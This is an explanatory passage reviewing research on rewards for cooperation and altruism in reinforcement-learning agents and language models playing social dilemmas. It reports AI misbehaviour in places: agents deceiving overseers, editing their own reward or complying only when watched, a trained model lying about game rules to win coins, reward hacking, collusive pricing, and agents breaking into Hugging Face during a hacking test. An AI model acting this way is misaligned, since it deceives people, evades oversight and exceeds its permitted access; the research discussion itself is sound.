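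A social reward might still fail. A capable AI could learn to deceive people into approving of it, or alter its own reward so that it no longer needs approval. It might also not value human approval, just as people rarely let an animal's preferences guide their behaviour. People are harder to corrupt in some of these ways, because they can't easily edit their own minds and others often catch them pretending.

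It is also unclear how to build the reward. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever she sees a robot follow a rule. The robot may learn to follow rules only when she can see it, or to make her believe it has followed them. Wu and Silva's agents earned nothing extra for a good deed nobody saw, but people can be proud of one if the hypothesis is right.

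## Rewards that include other agents' outcomes

An approval reward works only through somebody who sees what the agent did. A designer can leave the observer out and reward an agent directly for what happens to others. The simplest version is a weighted average:

reward = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × partner's payoff

In the donation game, helping changes the helper's reward by

−(1 − w)c + wb = w(b + c) − c

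Helping therefore raises the reward when w > c/(b + c). For b = 3 and c = 1, this threshold is 1/4. At w = 1/4, each of the partner's points counts a third as much as one of the agent's own, which matches the threshold of α = 1/3 in the previous section.

The condition doesn't depend on the discount factor or the partner's behaviour. An agent with w = 1/2 will learn to help in a single round, unseen, even if its partner never helps anyone. This makes the agent easy to exploit, because each time it helps, it loses 1 point and its partner gains 3, but its reward counts the result as a gain of 1.

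### Envy and guilt

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula that is harder to exploit, in which people dislike unequal outcomes. For N players with payoffs r₁ to r_N, player i's utility is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Both sums run over the other players. The α term penalises a player for earning less than others, and the β term for earning more. Hughes and colleagues, who used the formula in their 2018 experiments, describe the two terms as simplified models of envy and guilt.

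The table shows what an agent with this reward gets in one round of the donation game, in which both players choose at once.

| | Partner helps | Partner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent helps | 2 | −1 − 4α |
| Agent refuses | 3 − 4β | 0 |

If the partner helps, the agent does better by helping when β is above 1/4, the same threshold as for w. If the partner refuses, helping is worse at any β, and envy adds to the loss. The agent therefore helps only if it expects its partner to help. This protects it from exploitation, but two such agents can get stuck refusing each other.

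Players in Clean Up and Harvest collect apples at different times, so comparing their rewards at a single step would mean little. Hughes and colleagues instead compared running totals in which older apples gradually count for less, and they let every agent see everyone's total. They got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

Even a β of 0.05 matters, because the penalty recurs at every step for as long as the lead lasts. If the running total fades by 2.5 percent per step, an agent that stays ahead of everyone eventually loses 0.05/0.025 = 2 points before discounting for each apple it eats, twice the reward from the apple itself.

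The guilt term is the penalty mentioned earlier. It got groups to clean in Clean Up only if enough agents had it, and envy did not have the same effect. In Harvest, guilt helped a little when all five agents had it. Envy helped much more, even when only one agent had it, because envious agents punished those who took too much.

That punishment comes from a hostile motive, though one that still counts as other-regarding by the definition in the first section. Suppose an agent with α = 5 has a single rival who is 60 points ahead, and can give up 1 point to make the rival lose 50. Doing so narrows the gap by 49 points and immediately cuts the agent's penalty by 245. This motive was the more effective of the two at preserving the apples in Harvest.

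### A target for dividing rewards

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for a person's preference about how to divide resources between themselves and others. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) lists several types besides the purely selfish. Competitive people try to maximise their lead over others, prosocial people try to maximise the group's welfare, and altruistic people try to maximise the benefit to others.

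McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a reward by expressing the division as an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

reward = own reward − w × |target − θ|

The angle is 0° if only the agent earns anything, 45° if it earns as much as the others do on average, and 90° if only the others earn anything. Each agent has a target angle, called its orientation, and w sets how much reward it loses for missing that target.

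This differs from a weighted average because the angle depends only on the ratio of the rewards. An agent with a target of 45° incurs no penalty whether everyone earns 100 apples or one. The formula penalises an agent with a target of 0° whenever others earn anything, so that agent is not quite indifferent to them.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents that played in groups of five. In some populations, all agents had the same orientation, while in others, orientations varied around an average. The table gives the mean group return in Clean Up and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest where apples grow in separate patches and a patch dies once its last apple is gone.

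| Orientation (average, if mixed) | HarvestPatch, all alike | HarvestPatch, mixed | Clean Up, all alike | Clean Up, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 588 | – | −10 | – |
| 15° | – | 553 | – | 0 |
| 30° | – | 659 | – | 2 |
| 45° | 666 | 764 | 1 | 6 |
| 60° | – | 861 | – | 319 |
| 75° | – | 1,168 | – | 1,939 |
| 90° | 1,553 | – | 564 | – |

Populations with a moderate concern for others achieved almost nothing in Clean Up. The formula may partly explain this, since a group in which nobody earns anything counts as perfectly equal. McKee and colleagues also tuned the weight w on purely altruistic populations, so prosocial populations might have done better with a weight tuned for them.

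The best result in Clean Up came from mixed populations with an average target of 75°, which earned more than three times as much as pure altruists. An agent with a target of 90° loses reward by eating apples while others go without, so a group of such agents has little reason to harvest, though plenty to clean. In the purely altruistic populations, a small number of agents got most of the apples. Even a group of altruists may therefore benefit from having a few agents that are partly self-interested.

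Training all agents on a shared reward has another drawback. McKee and colleagues report that some agents in such groups take over the cooperative work and keep doing it no matter how much the group's membership changes. This looks more like a habit than a response to what the others need.

*Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (2020) adds more variety by randomizing how much agents care about one another and leaving them uncertain about it. An agent that doesn't know whether its partner has w = 0 or w = 1/2 can use the partner's behaviour to help predict how it will act later, so the agent has a reason to watch what others do and adjust to it. As the title indicates, agents trained this way learned to reciprocate and form teams.

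### Seeing a partner's need is not enough

An agent may know that its partner is in trouble without having any reason to help. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) separates this knowledge from the reason to help in agents rewarded for regulating their own energy. Each agent's drive D measures how far its energy is from a desired level, and its reward is proportional to how much D falls from one step to the next.

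Their simplest environment is based on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food and at each step either eats it or passes it to the other agent, the Partner, which can do nothing for itself. Each agent's energy is High or Low. It drops to Low with probability 0.1 per step and stays Low until the agent eats. The episode ends if either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row.

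Yoshida and Man compared four conditions:

- The Possessor knows and regulates only its own energy.
- It can also see the Partner's energy, which they call cognitive empathy.
- It cannot see the Partner's energy, but its drive becomes D = own drive + 0.5 × Partner's drive, which they call affective empathy.
- It has both.

Each condition had 20 trained agents. Agents that regulated only their own energy rarely passed food, whether or not they could see the Partner's energy, and their episodes stayed short. In both conditions with the coupled drive, the two agents survived for long periods.

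The payoffs explain the difference. The drive is about 0.05 when energy is High and 3.0 when it is Low. A well-fed Possessor that passes its food has a 10 percent chance of dropping to Low energy, which raises its drive by about 0.29 on average. Without the coupling, it gets nothing in return, even if it can see that the Partner is starving. With the coupling, feeding a hungry Partner lowers the Possessor's drive by about 1.47.

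The same pattern appeared on a grid, where the Possessor had to fetch food from one end and carry it to a Partner trapped at the other. Yoshida and Man also ran a version of this task in which the Possessor couldn't see the Partner's energy directly, only an expression made up of five numbers that a fixed network computed from that energy. Both agents had the same network, so the Possessor could learn to read its own expressions and then use what it had learned to read the Partner's. The table shows how many steps the pair survived on average. Ranges cover two ways of presenting the expression to the agent.

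| Possessor | Had learned to read expressions | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| Observes the Partner | 342–356 | 295–368 |
| Has the coupled drive | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,625–2,812 | 1,125–1,182 |

An agent uses 0.003 units of energy per step and dies at −1, so one that started at the desired level of 0 and never ate would last about 333 steps. The Possessors that only observed evidently let their Partners starve. The coupled agents did better even when they had never learned to read expressions, a result Yoshida and Man did not expect and could not fully explain.

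In a third environment, both agents could move around and find food, but either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. This gave even a selfish agent some reason to keep its partner alive. Agents without the coupled drive still didn't help, but the incentive was very weak. Accidents happened to each agent only about once in 2,000 steps, and with Yoshida and Man's discount factor of 0.99, all of an agent's expected future accidents together count as much as 0.05 of an accident now.

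Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* that agents that can be damaged and die may come to care for others without a designer adding the concern. Such an agent needs to keep its options open over a long future, and healthy partners help it do that. They add that it may start to treat reliable partners as extensions of itself. The first step gives the agent an instrumental reason to keep its partners healthy, like the investor's in the first section. The accident experiment doesn't refute this step, because its agents hardly looked more than a few hundred steps ahead.

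### Cutting the connection

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, rebuilt the comparison in a system simple enough to take apart. The acting agent doesn't learn. A hand-written planner simulates the available actions and picks the plan with the best score, using only the agent's own predicted internal state. The partner affects that state through

coupled distress = own shortfall + λ × partner's shortfall

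where a shortfall is how far an agent's energy is below the desired level.

In a one-step game, the agent starts with 0.55 energy and one piece of food, and its partner starts with 0.20 energy. The agent eats the food when λ is below about 0.91 and passes it to its partner when λ is higher. Eating leaves the agent with 0.79 and its partner with 0.19, while passing leaves them with 0.54 and 0.44, so the agent gives up 0.25 energy by helping.

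In a longer task, the agent had to fetch food from one end of a corridor and carry it past a hazard to a partner at the other end. Without the coupling, it never helped, even when it had access to the partner's energy level. With the coupling, it delivered the food at step 9 of 18 in all 64 runs, but the system has no randomness, so every run repeated the same sequence of events.

Sanyal then made what neuroscientists would call lesions. The agent stopped helping in both tasks when Sanyal switched off the coupling or fed it false information about the partner's energy. A sham lesion, which left the connection intact, had no effect. Even with the coupling on, the agent failed to help at any tested value of λ up to 1 when Sanyal made living and moving use more energy.

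Sanyal acknowledges that setting λ to zero removes the only way the partner could affect the agent's score, so the experiment can't rule out that observation would be enough in a richer system. He also argues that the coupling is more than a relabelled social reward, because it changes the agent's internal state and adds no separate term for the partner's welfare. The distinction is slight, because the coupled distress is one of the four quantities in the planner's score, which therefore includes λ times the partner's shortfall.

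The same is true of Yoshida and Man's agents. An agent that reduces the combined drive earns its own reward plus half its partner's, which is the same weight that the altruist in the first section gave to a recipient's gain. In these terms, Yoshida and Man found that agents helped only when their reward included the partner's outcome.

### Judging others by one's own rewards

All these designs give the learner some access to another agent's reward or internal state, except those in which it has to read expressions. Outside a simulation, an agent can usually see what happens to others but not how rewarding they find it. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does, then applies that model to what it sees happening to others. An agent that has earned 10 points by walking through a door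 can then recognise that another agent at the door is doing well.

They use these estimates in two ways. One adds a social term, such as inequity aversion, to the agent's reward. The other keeps the agent's own payoff as the reward but changes the learning update so that training also reinforces actions when others do better than expected. This means the training signal as a whole is not self-focused.

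The clearest test was Escape Room. With five agents, at least three must pull a lever at the same time, losing 1 point each, to open a door that gives 10 points to everyone standing at it. The best possible total is 17. Agents trained on their own reward never learned to open the door reliably. Agents with a purely benevolent preference, which rewards others' gains, averaged 15.7 when their updates used self-referenced estimates and 17 when they used the others' true rewards.

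In Clean Up, the division of apples among the agents varied more than the total number the group produced. The table gives averages over eight runs with five agents.

| What training included | Apples for the group | Apples for the poorest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 248 | 5 |
| Benevolence, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 |
| Benevolence, estimates added to the reward | 1,512 | 0 |
| Benevolence, estimates used in the update | 1,286 | 83 |
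| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 964 | 96 |
| Inequity aversion, estimates plus a forecast | 1,353 | 252 |

Benevolence with true rewards produced plenty of apples, but the two poorest agents did 96 percent of the cleaning. The formula doesn't discourage this, because an apple counts the same whichever of the others eats it. Replacing the true rewards with estimates made almost no difference, as long as the estimates entered the formula in the same way.

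The inequity-averse agents in the last row succeeded largely because of the forecast, which credits each agent with what it is likely to earn soon. Without it, an agent that is cleaning looks poor, and one that has just eaten looks rich, even though the cleaner is about to get apples too. The forecast doubled production for the inequity-averse agents that used estimated rewards. The agents with true rewards had no forecast, so comparing the two groups doesn't show that estimated rewards work better than true ones. When each agent could see only a small part of the map, the forecast became misleading, and the inequity-averse agents that relied on it harvested nothing unless they had a memory.

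Mohamed and colleagues also tried a version of Clean Up in which two of the five agents valued an apple at 2 points. A self-referenced agent judges every apple by its own value, so it can't detect this difference. This did little harm, because agents that saw the true rewards didn't give those two agents more apples either. But it shows that the method can produce concern based on what an agent would value in another's place, which may not be what the other values.

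In their results for a version of Harvest, control agents whose reward was just their own payoff, rescaled, scored highest on a measure that combines total production with equality. An equal division is therefore not enough to show that agents care about equality.

### Does helping survive a rising cost?

Most of these experiments measured the groups' success, not the agents' reasons. Mao and colleagues tried to measure reasons in the experiment from the first section, where helping required increasing sacrifice. They adapted a helping situation from research on toddlers, who will sometimes leave a fun toy to fetch something an adult needs.

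Two agents live in a world where red and yellow fruit grows on trees and shrubs. The tall agent can pick from both trees and shrubs and can digest all the fruit, but it can't tell red fruit from yellow. The short agent can digest only yellow fruit. It can't reach the trees or tell them from shrubs, and even at a shrub only 30 percent of its attempts to pick succeed. The tall agent doesn't need the short one, but the short one needs help and has to show which fruit it needs by trying to pick it.

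Mao and colleagues counted an act of help when the short agent tried and failed to pick a yellow fruit, the tall agent then picked and dropped it, and the short agent ate it. To vary how much the tall agent sacrificed by helping, they put the yellow fruit and the red fruit at opposite ends of the world, with a desert between them. The tall agent could eat nothing while crossing, so a wider desert meant going longer without food to help.

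They trained three tall agents with the guilt term of the inequity-aversion formula but no envy term, setting β to 0.75 for Agent A, 0.5 for Agent B and 0.25 for Agent C. The short agents learned only from their own fruit. Training used a fully mixed world and deserts of every odd size from 1 to 15. The agents were then tested with fixed weights on even sizes from 0 to 20. Except for the mixed world (size 0), every test size was new, and the largest were beyond the training range.

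All three helped less as the desert widened. Agent A consistently helped more than Agent B, while Agent C stopped helping once it required any sacrifice. The agents with more regard for others in their reward thus kept helping at greater sacrifice to themselves. However, no agent in the comparison was purely self-interested, since even Agent C had a guilt term. The comparison also had only one tall agent for each value of β.

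Mao and colleagues do not conclude that Agent A is the more moral agent, because it might be inflexible about everything. To rule that out, they require a second test showing that the agent responds normally to costs when the behaviour has no moral significance. They did not run that test, and they doubt that their agents would notice if the short agent disappeared.

### A motive, or the reward restated?

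Successful training should produce this ranking of the three agents. If an act of help adds v × β to an agent's reward and each step of desert reduces it by k, the agent does best to help until the desert is vβ/k steps wide. Tripling the weight β from 0.25 to 0.75 triples that width. The experimenter gave the three agents different weights, so their break points differ in the same order.

The result is still informative, because training could have produced agents that memorised what to do at each desert size or ignored the short agent's signals. Instead, the agents kept weighing help against its drawbacks in deserts they had never seen, without further reward, so they have a disposition in the sense of the first section. It is still unclear whether that disposition concerns the short agent.

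The tall agent could be helping in order to eat more itself, rather than out of altruism. The guilt term penalises it for being ahead, and it can avoid the penalty either by eating less or by getting the short agent to eat more. Each fruit the short agent eats lets the tall agent eat another without penalty. Starting the short agent well ahead could test this explanation. The penalty would then be zero, so an agent that only dislikes being ahead would have no reason to help, while an altruist would still respond to a request.

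Yoshida and Man's agents show more directly that the same reward can produce different dispositions. In the food-sharing game, two groups of Possessors had the same coupled drive, but only one group could see the Partner's energy. That group passed food mainly when the Partner was Low, while the other passed it often, regardless of need. If the Partner were permanently full, the group that couldn't see its energy would presumably keep passing it useless food, as the habitual helper would, while the group that could see it would have a cue to stop.

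Removing the coupling would also affect trained agents differently from Sanyal's planner. The planner uses the coupling in every choice, so it stops helping as soon as the coupling is removed. For Yoshida and Man's Possessors that couldn't see the Partner, the coupling affected only the reward. If it were removed after training, they would keep passing food until further training changed this behavior.

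## Language models trained on game payoffs

Almost all the agents described so far began training with random weights, so anything they learned about other agents came from their rewards. By contrast, developers first train a large language model to predict human-written text, which is full of people sharing, bargaining, holding grudges and guarding their reputations, and then train it to be a helpful assistant. It therefore behaves in recognisably social ways before anyone trains it on a game, and payoff training can strengthen that behaviour, remove it or leave it unchanged.

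Many models start out generous. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) reports that in single-round games GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, cooperated in 95 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas and split its money equally in 99 percent of dictator games. *Benchmarking Cooperation-Sustaining Mechanisms and LLM Agents in Social Dilemmas* cites a finding that earlier language models were more forgiving than people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

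People in the training text often split things equally, so a language model that gives half its money to a recipient who can't respond could easily be copying that pattern without giving any weight to what the recipient gains. The same gift would be some evidence of altruism if it came from an agent trained from scratch on its own reward.

Changing the text a language model is trained on can change how generous it is. *Social Priors* (2026) compares models trained on prosocial material with models trained on antisocial material. In its trust game, the model has $10 and decides how much to send to another player, who may send some money back. One model, OLMo, sent an unfamiliar person $2.3 before either kind of training, $3.4 after prosocial training and $1.1 after antisocial training. OLMo's stated expectations of how much it would get back don't explain this difference. When asked separately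 about sending the full $10, the prosocial version expected $12.6 back and the antisocial version expected $13.2. Other models in the study did expect more back after prosocial training, so expected returns could still explain their generosity.

### Training on the model's own payoff

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested whether this cooperative start survives training on payoffs. They had open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families play three two-player social dilemmas, and updated each agent on its own reward alone, like the independent learners of the second section. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, they labelled the actions A and B and left out the game's name so that the models couldn't recall what they had read about it. Every model at first earned more in this game than mutual defection would have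 given it, then drifted into greedy play. In the other two games, the Qwen models improved briefly before collapsing, and the Llama and Gemma models went straight to greedy play.

In one of these games, Trust-and-Split, two players each send a message and then ask for a share of ten coins. Before the messages, each player gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values each coin at 1 point. If they ask for more than ten coins in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests. Afterwards both players see both hands and both requests, so a player can remember a lie in the next round.

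If both players ask for all ten coins, each gets five, which are worth 50 points to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other. If the player with the losing hand asks for none, the partner gets all ten coins, worth 100 points. Asking for none is therefore a donation that gives up 5 points so the partner can gain 50. The trained agents told each other their hands honestly and then both asked for all ten coins. They averaged 27.5 points per round, out of a possible 50.

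The forgiveness that models learn from text may be part of the problem. Helping benefits a selfish learner only if its partner becomes less generous after a refusal. A partner that forgives everything is about as generous whether it is helped or refused, so the learner earns more by refusing.

Piche and colleagues also trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights against a fixed opponent, OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, run at low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to earn more reward than its opponent. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and the larger model accepted this. The reward contained no term for lying, but misleading the partner earned the model more coins.

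However, a model trained on payoffs may defect only because its training ignores the later rewards of cooperating. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small model from Google, on a prisoner's dilemma that is the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, plus 1 point for each player in every round. Its opponent played tit-for-tat, so cooperating gives a higher discounted return to any learner with γ above 1/3. The model learned to defect anyway, probably because Tennant and colleagues defined the reward for each move as the points from that round. If the update credits a move with only those points, γ is effectively zero, and the partner's cooperation in the next round doesn't count toward the move that prompted it.

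### Does the selfishness spread beyond the game?

In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans tested whether training a model to defect in one game also changes its behaviour on other tasks. They used reinforcement learning to maximise the model's own payoff in the iterated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent, and the model learned to defect. They then compared the trained model with the original on three tasks that were not part of the training. Two were the dictator game and a measure of social value orientation, the preference for how to divide resources that McKee and colleagues turned into a reward. The third was the Narcissistic Admiration and Rivalry Questionnaire, which psychologists use to measure how much people seek admiration and put down rivals.

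The trained model was consistently more selfish and individualistic than the original. Jiao and colleagues conclude that training on a narrow objective can shift a model's underlying social preferences beyond the task.

The results on two of the three tasks, the dictator game and the measure of social value orientation, have a simpler explanation. Both tasks offer amounts to divide, so a model that had learned to pick the option with the most points for itself would look selfish on both. The questionnaire offers no points, so a shift there suggests that training changed something broader. Perhaps people who exploit a generous partner in human writing also tend to boast and belittle others, so a model pushed towards one kind of behaviour may produce the other too. This would still be a change in the character the model portrays, and its answers about itself may not predict how it would treat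 others.

The choice of opponent also matters. A partner that keeps cooperating never punishes defection, so the model practised exploiting generosity. It would be useful to train the same model on its own payoff against a partner that repays help and punishes refusals. If the model were then more generous in the dictator game, the transfer would depend on the behaviour it had practised, not on the self-focused objective.

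Trained behavior can also transfer through something as superficial as a label. Tennant and colleagues called the two moves "action1" and "action2" during training, then gave their models three unrelated prompts that used the same labels but had no payoffs. The models tended to choose between the labels much as they had in the game, especially when the prompt mentioned a game or another agent's previous action. A researcher who saw only those choices might mistake them for a general preference.

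The effects of other training have spread much less. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to exploit flaws in its rewards and could sometimes find new exploits in unfamiliar environments, but whose character did not change more broadly. This doesn't contradict Jiao and colleagues, because it concerns cheating on tasks rather than unkindness to a partner, but it does show that a narrow reward needn't change everything a model does.

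Agents may also carry a skill, rather than concern for others, from training into new settings. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) covers games such as Avalon, in which players hide their roles and try to work out one another's. Trained agents did particularly well at inferring hidden roles from discussion and predicting others' decisions, and the changes in their social behaviour depended on the reward. These skills are useful both for helping others and for exploiting them.

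### Training on moral rewards

Tennant and colleagues trained the same small model on three other rewards. The table describes each reward and shows what the model learned against tit-for-tat over five runs.

| Reward | What it pays | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Own points | The model's payoff in the round | To defect |
| A norm | −3 for defecting against a partner that has just cooperated, otherwise 0 | Almost never to break the norm, and to cooperate in general |
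| Total points | Both players' payoffs added together | To cooperate |
| Own points and the norm | The payoff, minus 3 for breaking the norm | To cooperate about half the time, while avoiding breaking the norm |

The total-points reward counts the partner's payoff as much as the model's own, so cooperating raises it by b − c = 2 whatever the partner does. The norm forbids one kind of act and doesn't count the partner's payoff, but the model trained on it cooperated even where the norm allowed it to defect.

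Tennant and colleagues also trained models on their own points for 500 rounds of updates, then switched the reward to the norm or to total points for another 500. The models partly unlearned their selfish play. In later tests, they behaved much like models trained only on the moral rewards.

They then tested the models on four other games, with the weights fixed and the moves renamed "action3" and "action4". One of these games comes close to the first section's test in which help becomes useless to the recipient, because the players sometimes have to defect to get the highest total. A model that maximised the total would sometimes defect in that game, but the model trained on total points cooperated in every game, whatever its opponent had just done.

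Tennant and colleagues suggest that what the model learned from maximising the total payoff carried over less well to other games because it had only seen a game in which cooperating was best, or because it couldn't take the opponent's last move into account. Swapping the meanings of the two original labels also changed how the models behaved, because they had attached fixed meanings to the labels and couldn't reason about them in reverse. Both results look like habit. The norm of not defecting against a cooperator carried over better, and the model trained on it almost never broke it in any game. Following that norm only requires remembering the opponent's last move, whereas maximising the total requires working out the consequences of each move again in every new game.

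Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used imitation instead of reward. They wrote down two utility functions, calculated the best choices under each in economic games, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on those choices together with the reasoning behind them. One function cares only about the agent's own payoff. The other is called *homo moralis*, and its standard form is

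utility = (1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × own payoff if the partner acted the same way

The second term depends on what would happen if everyone did this. It is weighted by κ and works like the introspective reward that Anastassacos and colleagues gave their Q-learners.

Both fine-tuned models behaved differently from GPT-4o on problems outside the training games. In dilemmas about self-driving cars, both endorsed saving the larger number of lives. Of the two, only the selfish version became less willing to buy such a car when its own family would be at risk. The original GPT-4o consistently put others ahead of itself, even when the personal stakes were high.

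The models also set prices for one of two competing firms. Some prompts nudged them towards collusion and others towards competition. With the collusive prompts, GPT-4o charged close to the monopoly price, the selfish model charged less, and the moral model charged least, though still more than the competitive price. With the competitive prompts, the selfish model charged the competitive price and the moral model charged less.

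The moral model's low prices are puzzling because the *homo moralis* formula, applied to the two firms' profits, should have made it charge more than the selfish model. The formula gives weight to what a firm would earn if its rival charged the same price, and that profit is highest at the monopoly price. Perhaps the moral model's choices also reflected the customers' interests, or a general idea of decent conduct picked up from the reasoning in its training examples. GPT-4o's high prices, meanwhile, are cooperation with a rival at the customers' expense, so a cooperative model is not necessarily kind to everyone its choices affect.

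### Sharing the reward

Piche and colleagues also trained agents on the sum of both players' rewards, which is equivalent to w = 1/2 in the previous section's weighted average. Such agents should stand aside in Trust-and-Split, because the sum rises by 45 points when they do. The table gives average points per round for three kinds of agent, all trained from the same Qwen model. The last two columns show results against a greedy agent, which was trained on its own reward.

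| Training signal | With its own kind | Against a greedy agent | What the greedy agent got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed reward | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The agents trained on summed rewards came very close to the maximum of 50. They could do this only by claiming the coins when they valued them more and giving them up when their partner did. They therefore responded to how much their help was worth, unlike the small model that cooperated in every game. One likely reason is that the roles in Trust-and-Split keep changing, so always giving everything away would have earned less in training.

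They did badly against greedy agents. Under the rule for dividing coins, an agent would average 25 points if it asked for all ten coins when it had the winning hand and for none otherwise. These agents got only 17.5, so they must have asked for fewer than ten even when the coins were worth more to them. They had never needed to protect themselves from a partner that kept taking.

Advantage Alignment, the method in the last row, trains agents to be more careful. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than expected. Ordinary training reinforces an action in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A. Advantage Alignment uses

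A + h × S × B

Here B is the partner's advantage from the same action, S is a discounted sum of the agent's own recent advantages, and h is the weight on the extra term. Suppose h = 1 and the agent loses 1 point by an action that gives its partner 3. If the agent has recently done well, with S = 2, the result is −1 + 6 = 5 and training reinforces the action. If it has done badly, with S = −2, the result is −1 − 6 = −7 and training discourages it.

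The partner's outcome enters training, but whether it counts for or against an action depends on how the agent itself has been doing, which teaches the agent to reciprocate. The finished agents cooperated with one another, and when Piche and colleagues trained a new selfish agent against one of these agents, held fixed, the new agent learned that cooperating gave the highest payoff. The finished agents also took advantage of partners that cooperated unconditionally, as an investor would, getting 44.9 points to their partners' 37.1. Two of the eight training runs produced greedy agents, and the method failed on an OLMo model with settings chosen for Qwen.

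Some people have suggested that shared rewards explain an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated and described agents that gave up their own scores to get information that could help the others. Some agents kept helping after they had solved their own tasks. Such help is hard to explain if training had rewarded each agent only for its own answer.

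Suppose instead that five agents had trained together, and each received one point for every correct answer in the group. An agent can give up its 20 percent chance of solving its own task to raise each of the other four agents' chances by 10 percentage points. On average, the group gains 0.4 correct answers and loses 0.2, so the sacrifice increases the shared reward. If each agent were rewarded only for its own answers, the sacrifice would lower its reward. An agent that learned to make such sacrifices under the shared reward might keep making them in a test with separate scores, where they bring it nothing.

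OpenAI has said that it trains groups of agents that can communicate while working on the same task. It has also said that in rare cases agents without communication tools found other ways to collaborate during training, which it believes began as a generalisation from multi-agent training. This supports part of the hypothesis, but it doesn't establish that the agents shared a reward or that a shared reward caused the sacrifices. Piche and colleagues trained agents on summed rewards, and those agents kept yielding to greedy partners after training. This shows that generosity can continue after rewards are no longer shared, but these agents are much smaller models playing a much simpler game.

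Another possible explanation is obedience. In some systems, one agent assigns work to others, and developers may train all of them on the coordinator's result. An agent trained this way might give up its score because another agent told it to, without considering the group. Agents that care about the group's result should sacrifice more when the group stands to gain more, while obedient agents should sacrifice when they are told to. The incident seems to include both, since some agents acted on assignments from others and at least one weighed the group's benefit against its own risk. To separate the causes, researchers could train matched groups with shared and separate rewards, then test both with separate scores and no instructions.

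### Does reasoning make models selfish?

Since late 2024, developers have trained many models to reason at length before answering. Li and Shirado compared four such models with counterparts that answer more directly. In their public goods game, each of four players either keeps an endowment or contributes it to a pool, which is doubled and split equally among them. A contributor gets back half of what it puts in, so a player earns most by contributing nothing. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated in single-round games, and the average share it gave away in the dictator game.

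| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Share given as dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 96 | 50% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 16 | 20 | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | 100 | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 3 | 2 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 23 | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0 | 0 | 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 99 | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 96 | 93 | 32% |

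Every reasoning model cooperated less than its non-reasoning counterpart, but the size of the drop varied widely. The paired models usually also differ in other parts of their training, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. Claude provides the closest to a controlled comparison, because the same model can run with or without extended thinking. Its cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell by only four in 100 with extended thinking. DeepSeek-V3 was already defecting without the extra reasoning.

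When GPT-4o could give up points to punish a player who had treated someone else badly, it did so 98 times out of 100, while o1 did so 59 times. The reasoning models were not spiteful, and Li and Shirado describe o1 as withdrawing from both helping others and enforcing norms. This withdrawal lowered the reasoning models' own earnings when groups of four played the public goods game for ten rounds. Groups made up entirely of GPT-4o earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of o1 earned 740.

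In a separate experiment, Li and Shirado left the model unchanged and prompted GPT-4o to reason in steps. Its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96 percent with no added steps to 33 percent with 15. This isolates the effect of the prompt, but the prompt may have done more than lengthen the reasoning. GPT-4o wrote the list of steps itself, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", an instruction that would itself reduce cooperation.

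In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar divide in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, with each copy starting every round with 20 tokens. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally, so in a group of all seven, a copy got back 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed. In every round, copies could also join a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish one another. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than the 18.3 that people gave in the original human experiment. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 on average, and gave five tokens or fewer 69 percent of the time.

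Their results for another reasoning model, o3-mini, don't fit the idea that more reasoning means less cooperation. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at low reasoning effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The rise is only weak evidence that reasoning made the model more cooperative, because the high setting had a single run, in which 30 percent of contributions were very small.

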